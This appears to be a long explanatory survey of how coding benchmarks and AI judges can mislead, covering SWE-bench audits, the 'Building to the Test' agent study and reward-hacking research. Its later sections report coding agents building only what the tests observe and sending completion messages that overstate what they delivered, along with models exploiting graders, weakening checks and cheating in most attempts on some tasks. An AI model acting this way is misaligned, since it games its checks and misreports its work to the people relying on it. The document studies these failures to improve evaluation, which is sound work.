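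Suppose a language model gives a bad answer once in 1,000 tries. An expert would score good answers 0 and bad ones −1, but the judge scores good answers 0 and bad ones +1. Before optimization, the judge's average squared error is only 0.004. Optimization multiplies each answer's probability by a factor that grows exponentially with the judge's score, such as e^(10 × score). With this factor, bad answers become about 22,000 times more likely relative to good ones, and the optimized model gives them 96% of the time.

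Dandapanthula and colleagues propose finding these answers before the final training. They first optimize a copy of the language model against the flawed judge and sample its answers, giving extra weight to those it rarely produces. Experts score this "envelope sample", and the developer uses the scores to correct the judge. The developer then trains the original model against the corrected judge.

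If the example has 1,000 different bad answers, the theorems imply that after 1.8 million expert scores on ordinary answers, the final model would still, with 95% probability, give a bad answer at least a fifth of the time. About 20,000 scores on envelope samples would, with the same probability, almost eliminate bad answers. The calculation assumes that each expert score corrects the judge only for the exact answer scored. A real judge might generalize from a few examples, and would then need fewer scores in both cases.

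The researchers also tested the method on writing clinical notes and on a task measuring sycophancy, the tendency of a language model to tell people what they want to hear. Correcting the judge with envelope samples reduced overoptimization, but correcting it with ordinary answers did not. The method's theory assumes that the judge's scores are already fairly close to the experts', which Dandapanthula and colleagues acknowledge developers usually can't verify.

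## SWE-bench scores and maintainers' judgment

Developers of language models usually cite benchmark scores to show other people how good a finished model is. SWE-bench has been one of the most widely cited benchmarks for models that write code. It grades each answer by running software tests. In March 2026 METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, reported that when maintainers of the software reviewed AI-written fixes that had passed these tests, they accepted fewer than half.

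### From a merged fix to a graded task

SWE-bench uses the public history of Python projects on GitHub. Someone who finds a bug describes it in an "issue". Another person may then write a patch (a set of code changes) and submit it as a "pull request". The project's maintainers review the patch, often ask for changes, and merge it into the main version once they are satisfied. Careful contributors also add tests that would have exposed the bug.

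Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *SWE-bench*, collected about 90,000 pull requests from 12 popular projects. They kept those that maintainers had merged, that resolved an issue and that changed the project's tests. They then ran the tests with and without each fix and kept only the pull requests whose fix made at least one failing test pass, which left 2,294 tasks.

In each task, an AI system receives the issue and the code from before the fix, and writes a patch without seeing the new tests. The grader applies the patch and runs two groups of tests. The fail-to-pass tests fail on the old code and should pass once the bug is fixed. The pass-to-pass tests check that existing features still work. The task counts as resolved only if every test passes, and the score is the percentage of tasks resolved. In 60% of tasks, only one fail-to-pass test checks whether the bug is fixed.

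The original human fix, known as the gold patch, always passes because its author's tests are used to judge every fix. Some of those tests turned out to be unfair to other fixes. OpenAI therefore had software developers review 1,699 of the tasks, with three people checking each one, and released the 500 best as SWE-bench Verified in 2024. When SWE-bench first appeared, the best model resolved 1.96% of its tasks. By February 2026, the best score on Verified was 80.9%.

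### What a score claims

A score of 60% on SWE-bench Verified means that a system's patches passed the chosen tests on 300 of 500 tasks. This implies that the system can resolve 60% of the issues in real projects only if the tests pass correct patches and fail wrong ones, and the 500 tasks resemble other issues.

Construct validity is how well a score supports claims about what it is meant to measure. The SWE-bench website offers SWE-bench Verified for "reliable evaluation", and *Kozuchi Agent* (August 2026) still describes the benchmark as having "reliable evaluation tests".

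The tasks in SWE-bench Verified are a narrow sample of programming work. Brand and Denain (2025) report in *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?* that nearly half come from one project, the web framework Django. An experienced engineer could finish about 90% of all the tasks within an hour, and 87% are bug fixes. A programmer's job also includes designing new features and interpreting vague requests.

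The score also depends on the software around the model, called a scaffold or harness. This software runs the model in a loop as a coding agent, with tools to read files, edit them and run commands. Brand and Denain mention that a custom scaffold raised Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score on Verified from 62.3% to 70.2%. On another benchmark, Terminal-Bench, Gorinova, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, list results for Claude Opus 4.6 that range from 58.0% to 79.8% depending on the harness.

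### Wrong patches that pass

One SWE-bench task comes from SymPy, a Python library for algebra. With a certain setting switched off, SymPy raised an error about imaginary coordinates when creating the point (1, 2), although both numbers are real. An AI tool called CodeStory fixed this by skipping the check for imaginary numbers whenever the setting was off. The error disappeared and the tests passed, but SymPy would now accept a point with an imaginary coordinate. The gold patch corrected the check instead.

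In *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025) checked whether the passing patches of three AI tools were correct. SWE-bench runs only the test files that the original pull request changed. When the researchers also ran each project's other tests, 7.8% of the passing patches failed.

Next they had a language model write new tests to look for differences in behavior between each tool's patch and the gold patch. It found differences for 29.6% of the passing patches. Two patches can differ without either being wrong, so they inspected 77 of these cases by hand and judged 22 certainly incorrect. They estimated that about 11% of all passing patches were wrong, which had raised the tools' scores by about six percentage points.

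### METR's review by maintainers

Wang and colleagues asked whether a patch behaves correctly. METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) judged patches by a stricter standard, whether the project's maintainers would merge them.

METR recruited four active maintainers, two from the machine-learning library scikit-learn and one each from Sphinx, which produces documentation, and pytest, which runs tests. Together these projects supply 95 of Verified's 500 tasks. The maintainers reviewed 296 patches by five models: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5. Of these patches, 265 had passed the tests. METR used the other 31, which had failed, only to look for false fails.

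The maintainers also reviewed 47 gold patches. METR told them that people had written some of the patches but did not say which. They worked on GitHub as usual, but without the automatic checks that normally run on a new patch, so METR told them the patches had passed tests. It also asked them to ignore missing tests, because it had not prompted the agents to write proper ones.

For each patch, the maintainer either accepted it or requested changes and gave a main reason:

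- **Core functionality:** the patch did not fix the issue, or contained bugs.
- **Other code:** the patch broke something else in the project.
- **Code quality:** the patch was wordy, for example, or ignored the project's conventions.

All three reasons occurred among patches that had passed, in proportions that varied by model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests far more often than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but more of its passing patches had faults in core functionality. With Claude Opus 4, many patches that would previously have failed the tests passed them and fell short only on quality. Claude Sonnet 4.5 mainly improved quality, while GPT-5 was substantially weaker on quality than the Claude models.

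A rejection therefore does not always mean that the tests were wrong. A patch with clumsy code may fix the bug perfectly, which is enough for someone who only wants the bug gone, but a maintainer has to read and change that code for years. METR also tried a more lenient standard, counting every passing patch that a maintainer rated more than 80% of the way to being mergeable, and the test scores were still 23.8 points higher.

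### Adjusting for the reviewers' own noise

The maintainers accepted only 68% of the gold patches, all of which their projects had previously merged. Some of their rejections of AI patches must therefore also reflect individual taste or a change in standards.

METR adjusted for this by dividing each model's merge rate by the rate for gold patches:

adjusted merge rate = merge rate / 0.68

If maintainers would merge a model's patches on 34% of tasks, its adjusted rate is 50%. The test scores need no adjustment because all the gold patches pass the tests.

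Test scores were on average 34.9 percentage points higher than merge rates before the adjustment and 24.2 points higher after it, with a standard error of 2.7 for the adjusted gap. These gaps imply an average test score of about 58% and a merge rate of about 23%, or about a third after the adjustment. Maintainers therefore rejected roughly 60% of the passing patches outright, or a little over 40% after the adjustment.

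The adjustment assumes that reviewers reject a good AI patch as often as a gold patch and never accept a bad one. It also relies on only 47 gold patches, and METR's error margins leave out the resulting uncertainty. With a sample that small, the true acceptance rate for gold patches could be anywhere from about 55% to 80%, which would put the adjusted gap between about 16 and 29 points. The gap could be smaller still if some reviewers recognised gold patches as already merged and judged them more leniently.

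For its main results, METR assumed that a maintainer would never merge a patch that fails the tests. Given this assumption and the figures above, about 36% of the patches that maintainers would reject passed the tests. A pass therefore multiplies the odds that a patch is mergeable by a little under 3. That is useful evidence, but much weaker than a reader might expect from a benchmark that experts checked by hand.

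METR measured the reviewers' noise by comparing their judgments with past decisions rather than with one another's. The two scikit-learn maintainers divided the patches between them, and the other projects had one reviewer each. The adjusted gap was 18.3 points for scikit-learn, 23.3 for Sphinx and 43.1 for pytest, but these figures don't show whether pytest has higher standards or just a stricter reviewer.

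Having two people grade the same patches would help, but their raw agreement can mislead. Two reviewers who each accept 90% of patches at random will agree 82% of the time. Researchers therefore use statistics such as Cohen's kappa, which subtracts the agreement expected from chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa is zero for the two random reviewers. In *Measurement Without Validity*, Caban (2026) surveyed 55 papers on evaluating AI agents and found that 26 reported no statistic of this kind. He chose the papers to illustrate particular problems, so the share may differ across the field. He also warns that a high value does not prove validity, since reviewers can agree because they all received the same distorted information.

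### The trend and METR's limits

METR also tested whether maintainers' merge rates rise as fast as test scores. Adjusted merge rates rose 9.6 points a year more slowly, but the standard error was 5.5, so the difference was not significant at the usual 5% level. The difference shrank to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1, when METR kept only models that had been the best available at their release. For scikit-learn, merge rates rose faster than test scores. METR calls these results weak evidence that the gap is widening.

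The difference in level looks larger when METR expresses it as a time horizon, the length of task (in human working time) at which a model succeeds half the time. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a horizon of about 50 minutes when judged by the tests and 8 minutes when judged by the maintainers. Both figures are rough because most tasks in SWE-bench Verified are short.

METR does not claim that the models were incapable of writing acceptable patches. Each agent had one attempt, whereas a human contributor can revise a patch after a maintainer comments on it. Better instructions might also have fixed many of the quality problems. The study covers one benchmark and one harness. Its newest model is now about a year old, and maintainers may change their standards as they see more AI-written code. METR still considers benchmarks useful for comparing models, but advises forecasters to treat them as only one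 piece of evidence.

### OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified

METR looked mainly for bad patches that pass the tests. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) reported that many tasks have tests that reject good patches.

OpenAI ran its o3 model 64 times on the benchmark and selected the 138 tasks that o3 did not solve consistently. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task, and another team checked any problem they reported. They found serious flaws in 59.4% of the 138 tasks.

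In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests were too narrow because they required implementation details that were not in the issue. For example, one task was to make pylint, a program that checks Python code, read type annotations when drawing diagrams. The gold patch happened to add a function called `get_annotation`, and the tests import it by name. A patch that solves the problem without a function of that name fails at the import, before the tests can check its behavior.

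Another 18.8% had tests that checked for things outside the task description. The gold patch for one SymPy task fixes three issues. The task describes only one of them, but the tests cover all three, so a model that fixes only the described issue fails. The remaining 5.1% had other flaws.

OpenAI also found contamination: tasks or solutions had appeared in models' training data. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company had judged almost impossible. One required a parameter called `edit_only` that the task description didn't clearly specify, and the model's written reasoning showed that it had learned the parameter from a later version of Django. OpenAI then used GPT-5 to prompt three models about the tasks. Given only a task's ID, Gemini 3 Flash reproduced details of the description and the gold patch word for word.

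A model that remembers the name a test requires can pass where an equally good programmer would fail. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro. Epoch AI, the research organisation that supplied METR's agent runs, now labels its *SWE-bench Verified* page "Flawed".

### The audit of SWE-bench Pro

SWE-bench Pro has longer and more varied tasks, but they also come from the history of software projects. The best score on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. In July 2026, OpenAI reported an audit of these tasks in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* and withdrew the recommendation.

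An automatic filter flagged 286 tasks as suspicious based on their instructions, their tests and some models' attempts. OpenAI then reviewed these in two ways. AI agents investigated each task several times, running tests and reading the project's code, before a researcher made the final decision. This process labelled 200 tasks as broken, or 27.4% of the benchmark. Separately, five engineers reviewed each task, and this review labelled 249 as broken, or 34.1%.

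The reviewers sorted the flaws into four categories:

- **Overly strict tests** require unstated details of the implementation, like the narrow tests in Verified.
- **Underspecified prompts** leave out requirements that the tests enforce.
- **Low-coverage tests** check too little, so incomplete fixes can pass.
- **Misleading prompts** point the model towards behaviour that the tests reject.

The engineers and the agents disagreed most about low-coverage tests, which the engineers judged to be the main flaw in 9.4% of all tasks and the agents in 4.1%. Overall, OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken. Both reviews started from the same 286 tasks, so both would miss any flawed tasks that the filter missed.

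A system can pass a broken task. The engineers judged 482 of the 731 tasks to be sound. The best system scored 80.3%, or about 587 passes, so it must have passed at least 105 of the broken tasks. Some of these probably had low-coverage tests, and in others the model may have guessed or remembered the unstated requirement.

These benchmarks grade OpenAI's own models, so OpenAI has a reason to blame failures on the tests. But the audits also count against its models, since they report contamination in GPT-5.2 and tests that incomplete fixes can pass.

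### Why METR and OpenAI found different error rates

METR also looked for false fails, meaning patches that the tests rejected but a maintainer would have merged. It examined 31 failing patches across 27 tasks and found false fails on only one task. This does not necessarily contradict OpenAI's finding that more than half of the tasks it audited were flawed, because the two organisations examined different samples and counted different things.

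| Source | Sample from Verified | What counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR | 27 tasks with failing AI patches, not chosen at random | A maintainer would merge a failing patch | 1 of 27 (3.7%) |
| OpenAI | 138 tasks that o3 did not solve consistently | The tests or description had a serious flaw | 82 of 138 (59.4%) |
| Brand and Denain | 40 of the 85 tasks that none of five leading systems solved | The task was invalid | 14 of 40 (35%) |

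OpenAI checked tasks that good models tend to fail. These are the most likely to have flawed tests, because a good model will usually fail a task that nobody can pass fairly. If the 362 tasks OpenAI didn't check were all sound, the 82 flawed ones would make up 16.4% of the benchmark. Brand and Denain, who also started with hard tasks, estimated that 5–10% of the whole benchmark was invalid.

A flawed test also cannot wrongly fail a patch that is incorrect anyway. METR counted a false fail only if the agent's patch was good enough to merge. Its maintainers rejected a third of the gold patches, so they probably also rejected some good patches that had failed the tests. Even in a random sample, one case in 27 would be compatible with a true rate of nearly 20%.

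The strength of the model matters as well. Suppose the tests wrongly reject 10% of correct patches and wrongly accept 20% of incorrect ones. Three models each attempt 500 tasks:

| | Weak model | Middling model | Strong model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct patches | 200 | 300 | 450 |
| Correct patches rejected (false fails) | 20 | 30 | 45 |
| Wrong patches accepted (false passes) | 60 | 40 | 10 |
| Patches that pass | 240 | 310 | 415 |
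| Score | 48% | 62% | 83% |
| True share of correct patches | 40% | 60% | 90% |
| False fails as a share of all failures | 8% | 16% | 53% |

Although the tests are the same, test errors account for 8% of the weak model's failures and 53% of the strong model's. Both findings can therefore be right, because METR's patches came from models of very different strength, while OpenAI studied the tasks that remained hard for one strong model.

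If t is the true share of correct patches, f the share of correct patches that the tests reject and p the share of wrong patches that they accept, then

score = t(1 − f) + (1 − t)p

False passes raise the score and false fails lower it. These errors nearly cancel for the middling model, so its score of 62% is close to its true success rate even though 70 of its 500 results are wrong. The weak model's score is too high and the strong model's is too low, so their scores differ by 35 points when the real difference is 50. In practice, error rates also vary between models. For instance, a contaminated model may pass narrow tests that reject other models' correct patches.

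### A review of 445 benchmarks

SWE-bench has had unusually thorough checks, and other benchmarks may have similar problems that nobody has measured. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks from papers at six leading conferences. A team of 29 experts recorded what each benchmark was supposed to measure, which tasks it used, how it scored them and what its creators concluded.

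Of these papers, 78.2% defined what they were measuring, but 47.8% of the definitions were contested, as with "harmlessness". Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. Only 16.0% of the papers used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty to compare models, so readers often couldn't tell whether a two-point lead was just luck. About half (53.4%) gave some evidence of construct validity, and 31.2% compared their benchmark with a more realistic setting, as METR later did for SWE-bench.

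These figures also rest on human judgment. Two reviewers read 46 of the papers, and their agreement, corrected for chance, averaged 0.52, where 1 is perfect. The percentages are therefore less certain than their decimal places suggest.

SWE-bench does well on several of these points, because it uses real issues and code, and tests that the projects themselves adopted. METR's result shows why realistic tasks aren't enough. The benchmark's tests replaced the maintainer's review, which decides what happens to a patch in actual software development. Bean and colleagues recommend that benchmark designers define what they want to measure, keep unrelated skills from affecting the score and analyse the weaknesses of any data they reuse. The first recommendation would require the designers of a coding benchmark to say whether "resolved" means that the bug is gone or that the project would accept the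 patch.

### Proofs in place of tests

A test suite checks a limited number of inputs, so a program can pass every test and still fail on other inputs. Amrollahi, Karimi and colleagues argue in *AI Coding Benchmarks Need Proofs, Not Just Tests* that benchmarks should also require mathematical proofs. Each task would include a formal specification, a precise statement of what the program must do. The model would submit its program with a proof that the program meets the specification for every permitted input, and the proof checker Lean would check each step.

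One example is a SymPy function that lists derangements, which are rearrangements of a list that leave no item in its original place. The old code compared each rearrangement with a sorted copy of the list instead of the list itself, which works if the list is already sorted. But given [1, 0], it compares against [0, 1] and accepts [1, 0] as a derangement of itself. SymPy's tests didn't catch the bug. The specification requires every accepted rearrangement to differ from the original list at every position. Only the corrected code meets this requirement.

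A specification can also be wrong, and this one is deliberately incomplete. A useless filter that rejects every rearrangement satisfies it, because the filter never breaks the rule. The invoicing test that loops over an empty list passes for the same reason. Amrollahi and colleagues accept that such vacuous specifications are a real danger and want human experts to review every specification. They argue that this is easier than reviewing tests, because a reviewer can read the requirement in one place in a specification but has to infer it from a set of test examples.

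Their experiment shows that the method can still prove only a small share of programs correct. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote programs for 189 small tasks in a benchmark called Verina, and 142 of them passed the tests. With up to 50 attempts at a proof, the model proved 29 of those correct. It was also asked to prove the other 113 wrong but could not do so for any of them, so they had no verdict. On a second benchmark, it proved one program correct out of the 60 that passed the tests.

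Amrollahi and colleagues concede that most of the unproved programs are probably correct, so these results don't show that tests accept many wrong programs. A proof is very strong evidence that a program meets its specification, but a missing proof is only weak evidence that it doesn't, as long as models fail to prove so many correct programs. Newer models may do better on small functions, but proofs about large projects with many interacting files are much harder, and the researchers leave that problem open. They wrote specifications for six past bugs from SWE-bench projects, selected from about twenty attempts.

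A specification can also demand too much. One written from the SymPy pull request that fixed three issues would probably have covered all three, so a model that correctly fixed the one issue it was told about could not have proved its patch correct. Designers can detect both kinds of mistake by testing a specification on several programs whose quality they already know. It should accept different correct solutions and reject faulty ones, including the filter that rejects everything.

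Gorinova and colleagues, who work for the software vendor Tessl, suggest a less demanding change, which is to keep tests but stop deriving them from one gold patch. The tests would check properties that any correct solution must have, or compare the submitted solution's behaviour with that of several different implementations. The benchmark would also state which behaviours it requires. This could remove many of the narrow tests that OpenAI found, and models would not have to provide proofs.

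Neither proposal would fully replace a maintainer's review. A proof that a function returns the right answer does not show that the code is easy to read or follows the project's conventions. Gorinova and colleagues would grade some of these qualities, for example by checking that a patch reuses existing code instead of duplicating it. But they think the central open problem is how to write such rules without prescribing a particular solution.

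## Coding agents that pass the check and miss the request

On SWE-bench, an AI system writes its patch without seeing the tests used to grade it. People who use coding agents at work often let the agent run the tests and revise the code until it passes. In June 2026, researchers at Microsoft compared the two setups. Most of the agents that ran the tests scored almost perfectly, but the code that passed was often missing from the product the researchers had requested.

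### A library and its demonstration program

Ma, Kereopa-Yorke and Schultz (2026), in *Building to the Test*, asked two agents to rebuild the table component of Fluent UI, which Microsoft uses in products such as Teams. People can sort the table, select rows and resize columns. The original works with React, a framework for building web pages, and the agents had to write a version for another framework, Angular. The original code was their specification for how the new table should behave. Both agents used GitHub's Copilot command-line tool, one with Claude Opus 4.7 and the other with GPT-5.5.

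The task was to write a library, code that other programmers can use in their own programs. The instructions required reusable components and ruled out "monolithic demos". A library displays nothing by itself, so testing this one required a demonstration program that called it and showed its tables in a browser. The researchers' 222 tests clicked, typed and dragged in this program and checked that it behaved like the original. The original passed all 222, so a faithful copy could too.

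Each agent did the task three times under each of three conditions, for a total of 18 runs. In the first condition, the agents had no access to the tests. In the second, they could run the tests and see each test's name and result but not its code, and they had instructions to use the tests as an aid and "not as the goal". In the third, they had the same access without this warning.

| Access to tests | Model | Scores out of 222 | Runs with a feature missing from the library or unused |
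|---|---|---|---|
| None | Claude Opus 4.7 | 165, 177, 189 | 0 of 3 |
| None | GPT-5.5 | 148, 166, 173 | 0 of 3 |
| With warning | Claude Opus 4.7 | 222, 222, 222 | 0 of 3 |
| With warning | GPT-5.5 | 161, 221, 222 | 2 of 3 |
| Without warning | Claude Opus 4.7 | 222, 222, 222 | 2 of 3 |
| Without warning | GPT-5.5 | 221, 221, 222 | 3 of 3 |

The agents without access delivered real but incomplete libraries, which failed between 33 and 74 of the researchers' tests. They had written unit tests (small tests of individual pieces of code), but these did not test the table in a browser as a user would use it. One agent, whose library failed 33 tests, had considered a browser test but decided that its unit tests were enough.

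With access, 11 of the 12 runs scored 221 or 222. In the other run, GPT-5.5 never ran the tests, and its library scored 161.

The researchers then checked four features in each run: selecting rows, sorting, resizing columns and moving with the arrow keys. In 7 of the 12 runs with access, the demonstration program handled at least one of these features itself. Across those runs, the library lacked the feature in 8 cases. In another 12 cases, the library had the feature but the demonstration program never used it. For example, one library drew a column's resize handle and reported how far someone had dragged it, but only the demonstration program calculated the new width. A programmer who installed that library would have to write the rest of the resizing code herself.

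This could not be detected from the score. All seven of these runs scored at least 221, as did four of the five runs whose demonstration program used the library for every feature. The likelihood ratio for a score that high is therefore 0.8/1, or 0.8. With so few runs, this is indistinguishable from 1, so a high score was no evidence that the tested features were in the library.

### The no-op ablation

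The researchers found the unused features by reading the code and looking for places where the demonstration program called the library. They confirmed the result with a no-op ablation, an experiment that disables part of a system to see what depends on it. The experimenter replaces the working part of a component with an instruction that does nothing (a no-op), keeps the component's name and inputs so that the program still compiles, and runs the tests again.

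This simplified Python example shows a library and a demonstration program that doesn't use it:

```python
# In the library
def resize(table, column, change):
    table.width[column] = max(80, table.width[column] + change)

# In the demonstration program
def on_drag(table, column, change):
    table.width[column] = max(80, table.width[column] + change)
```

A test drags the edge of a column and measures its new width. The browser calls `on_drag`, which does the calculation itself and never calls `resize`, so the test still passes if someone replaces the body of `resize` with `pass`, Python's no-op. If `on_drag` did call `resize`, the same change would stop the column from moving and the test would fail.

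In the experiment, a GPT-5.5 run and a Claude run both scored 222 and passed all 29 tests of column resizing. When the researchers disabled each library's resizing component, the GPT-5.5 library still passed all 29 tests, while the Claude library failed 12.

Without the Claude result as a control, the unchanged score for GPT-5.5 might have meant that the tests could not detect a broken resizing component at all. The researchers disabled all 12 unused components, and the tests of the corresponding features gave the same results as before. They also disabled two arrow-key components that the demonstration programs did use. In those runs, the number of passing tests fell from 34 to 19 and from 34 to 27.

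Mutation testing also changes a program and reruns its tests, but it does so to judge the tests. Here the tests could already detect a missing feature, and the aim was to find out which copy of the feature they exercised. An unchanged score doesn't show that the disabled component was faulty. GPT-5.5's unused resizing code may have worked perfectly, but the 222 passes were no evidence either way.

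### Completion statements and delivered code

Each agent decided for itself when to stop, and the final messages that Ma and colleagues quote describe the work as finished.

| Run | Final message | Delivered code |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, without warning | Added services for selection, sorting and sizing; 222 tests passed | The services existed, but the demonstration program used none of them |
| GPT-5.5, without warning | Implemented the component library; 222 tests passed | The library displayed tables but could not select, sort or resize |
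| GPT-5.5, without warning | Implemented standalone components, sorting, selection and resizing; 222 tests passed | One file of 1,758 lines and no library |
| Claude Opus 4.7, no access to tests | Implementation complete and verified | A real library that failed 57 of the 222 tests |

The first message is literally true, since the agent did add those services. It is misleading because "222 tests passed" comes straight after the list of services, so a reader would assume the tests had covered them. The second and third messages describe a library that could do more than the one delivered, or one that did not exist. In both of those runs, the researchers themselves counted 221 passes, perhaps because one test was unreliable.

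The notes an agent wrote while working were also not a reliable sign of whether it had met the request. In one run with missing features, GPT-5.5 planned to "implement only the behavior the harness can observe". In another run, Claude similarly wrote about finding the minimum that the tests expected, but its demonstration program used the library for all four features.

Ma and colleagues discuss two explanations. The agents may have known that the tests were only a proxy and tried to pass them anyway, or they may not have noticed that the library was incomplete. The notes about the tests support the first explanation, while the final messages support the second. The experiment can't establish which is correct, but a programmer receiving the library would have the same problem either way.

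### One task and two agents

The experiment shows that building to the test can happen, but not how often it happens elsewhere, because it covers only one task, two models and one version of one coding tool. Even for these agents and this task, 7 runs out of 12 is compatible with a true rate of about 30% to 85%.

The warning's effect is also uncertain. Claude used its library for every feature in all three runs with the warning, but in only one of the three without it. If the warning made no difference and two of Claude's six runs would have fallen short anyway, both would be in the group without the warning one time in five. GPT-5.5 left features missing or unused in two of its three runs despite the warning.

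The agents with access to the tests also received the original's demonstration pages, which may have encouraged them to put behaviour in pages of their own. The agents without access had not built a demonstration program that the tests could use, so the researchers wrote one for each of their six libraries and connected it to the library. The zeros in the first two rows of the results table therefore partly reflect the researchers' work. One of the six libraries lacked a component for arrow-key navigation, but the audit recorded no problem with that library.

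Access to the researchers' tests had a side effect even where the library was in use. All three Claude runs without access included 10 or 11 files of the agent's own tests and the file needed to publish the library. None of the six Claude runs with access included either. GPT-5.5 also wrote no tests of its own in its six runs with access. In one of those runs it never used the researchers' tests, so knowing that tests exist may be enough to stop an agent from writing its own.

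### Reward hacking

Ma and colleagues distinguish building to the test from reward hacking in the narrow sense, which means exploiting a flaw in the grader, such as one that lets a program pass without doing the task. Their tests had no such flaw, the agents never tampered with them, and the tested behaviour really worked in the demonstration program. But the tests were incomplete, because none of them checked that the behaviour came from the library.

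METR uses a broader definition of cheating, which includes exploiting a bug in the evaluation or using a strategy that the task disallows. The Microsoft task disallowed monolithic demos, so the single file of 1,758 lines could count as cheating under METR's definition even though the agent did not tamper with the grader. Cheating rates from studies that use different definitions are therefore hard to compare.

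METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) reports that OpenAI's o3 reward hacked in 0.7% of runs on HCAST, a collection of software tasks. On RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, the rate was about 30%, more than 43 times higher, and on one task o3 eventually did it in every run. The RE-Bench tasks let the model see the whole scoring function, which may have made weaknesses easier to find, and the tasks may also have been harder.

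These rates count only the cases METR detected. It looked for suspiciously high scores and had another model read the runs, then checked the flagged ones by hand. When METR compared the two methods on a set of Claude 3.5 Sonnet runs, each found cases the other missed, so the true rates may be considerably higher.

Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025), in *ImpossibleBench*, avoided most of this problem by taking tasks from existing benchmarks and changing a test so that it contradicted the instructions. For example, the instructions might require a function that recognises prime numbers, while a test requires it to reject 7. A model that follows the instructions must fail, so every pass is a violation. On one version based on SWE-bench, GPT-5 passed 76% of the tasks. It passed 54% on a version with two tests that contradicted each other, and only 2.9% on short programming puzzles with one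 changed answer. These tasks had no honest solution, so the figures don't show how often a model cheats when one is available.

The two studies seem to disagree about whether instructions help. Rogero (2026), in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, reproduces METR's results for one task, where o3 planned to cheat in 80% of runs both with and without the instruction "Please do not cheat". Other wordings gave rates between 70% and 95%, but with 20 runs each, these differences could be chance. But in ImpossibleBench, the strictest instructions reduced GPT-5's cheating rate on the puzzles with contradictory tests from 92% to 1%. They told the model to stop and explain if it found a faulty test, which gave it an acceptable way to finish without a pass. On the SWE-bench version, stricter wording helped much less, reducing the rate from 66% to 54%. Adding an explicit option to hand the task to a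 human reduced it further to 9%, though this did little for Claude Opus 4.1.

Rogero's survey also collects newer figures. METR found that Claude Opus 4.6 tried to cheat in about 80% of attempts on an early version of a benchmark called MirrorCode. Cursor, a programming tool company, used a model to review 731 runs by Claude Opus 4.8 on SWE-bench Pro, and the model classified 63% of the successful runs as having retrieved a known solution instead of working one out. Outside benchmarks, the research organisation Transluce found in records of real coding sessions that agents often overstated their success or weakened checks on their work. It classed nearly 2% of the sessions as severe cases. The evidence is mixed on whether more capable models cheat more often.

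### Three time horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol

When a model cheats often, its measured ability depends heavily on how the evaluator scores the runs in which it cheated. In June 2026, METR (2026) published three estimates of the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol from a single set of runs.

| Treatment of detected cheating | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
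| Drop the runs | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

Suppose a model makes ten attempts at tasks of the same length. It solves three honestly, fails three honestly and cheats in four. Its success rate is 30% if cheating counts as failure, 50% (three out of six) if the evaluator drops those attempts, and 70% if cheating counts as success. A model's time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds 50% of the time, so these tasks are longer than its horizon under the first rule, exactly at its horizon under the second and shorter than its horizon under the third.

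Each rule has a different weakness. Counting cheating as failure, METR's usual method, shows how often the model delivers a legitimate solution, but it may understate the model's ability, since the model might have solved some of those tasks without cheating. Counting cheating as success measures the ability to defeat the grader along with the ability to do the task. Dropping the runs would be fair if the model cheated equally often on tasks it could and couldn't solve, but it may cheat more on the ones it can't. Dropping them also left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that matter most for the estimate, which helps explain the very wide interval. Undetected cheating counts as success under all three rules.

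METR does not consider any of the three figures robust. It judged that GPT-5.6 Sol was not significantly beyond other leading models, but based this on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI had supplied. OpenAI also had the right to review METR's post before publication. METR says this did not change its conclusions.

### Filtering attempts and revising them

A developer can use a test in two ways to help get working code from an agent. She can have the agent write many separate programs and keep the first that passes, or have it write one program and revise it until it passes.

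Suppose that separate attempts at a task are correct with probability c, that a correct program passes with probability s and that a wrong one passes with probability f. The probability that a passing program is correct is

P(correct | pass) = cs / (cs + (1 − c)f)

The number of attempts does not appear in this formula. If c is 0.2, s is 1 and f is 0.05, a passing program has an 83% chance of being correct, whether it was the first attempt or the fiftieth. Ten attempts raise the chance of getting a passing program from 24% to 94%, but about one passing program in six is still wrong. Each program is tested only once here, unlike when an unreliable test is rerun and the same broken program gets several chances to pass.

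Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, showed that the reliability of the tests limits what extra attempts can achieve. They filtered programs with the ordinary tests of two benchmarks, then checked those that passed with much larger test sets. Passing programs from weaker models were more often wrong. Some of these models could not have matched a single attempt by GPT-4o, even with unlimited attempts. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) found the same link between a model's accuracy and its rate of false passes on updated versions of both benchmarks and on a third.

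The formula applies to one task at a time. Across many tasks, a late pass is less reliable, because the agent has usually solved the easy tasks by then. Suppose half the tasks are easy, with 80% of attempts correct, and half are hard, with 2% correct. As before, all correct programs and 5% of wrong ones pass.

| Attempt that first passes | Share of these passes that are correct |
|---|---|
| 1 | 93% |
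| 2 | 78% |
| 3 | 52% |
| 5 | 30% |

However many attempts are made, a passing program is correct 99% of the time on an easy task and 29% of the time on a hard one. The overall share of passing programs that are correct falls with more attempts because later passes come mostly from hard tasks. In Stroebl and colleagues' experiments, when wrong programs were penalized, the best number of attempts was often below ten, even if computing was free. The wrong programs that passed also followed style rules less well than the correct ones. Maintainers rejected many passing patches on SWE-bench for this kind of fault.

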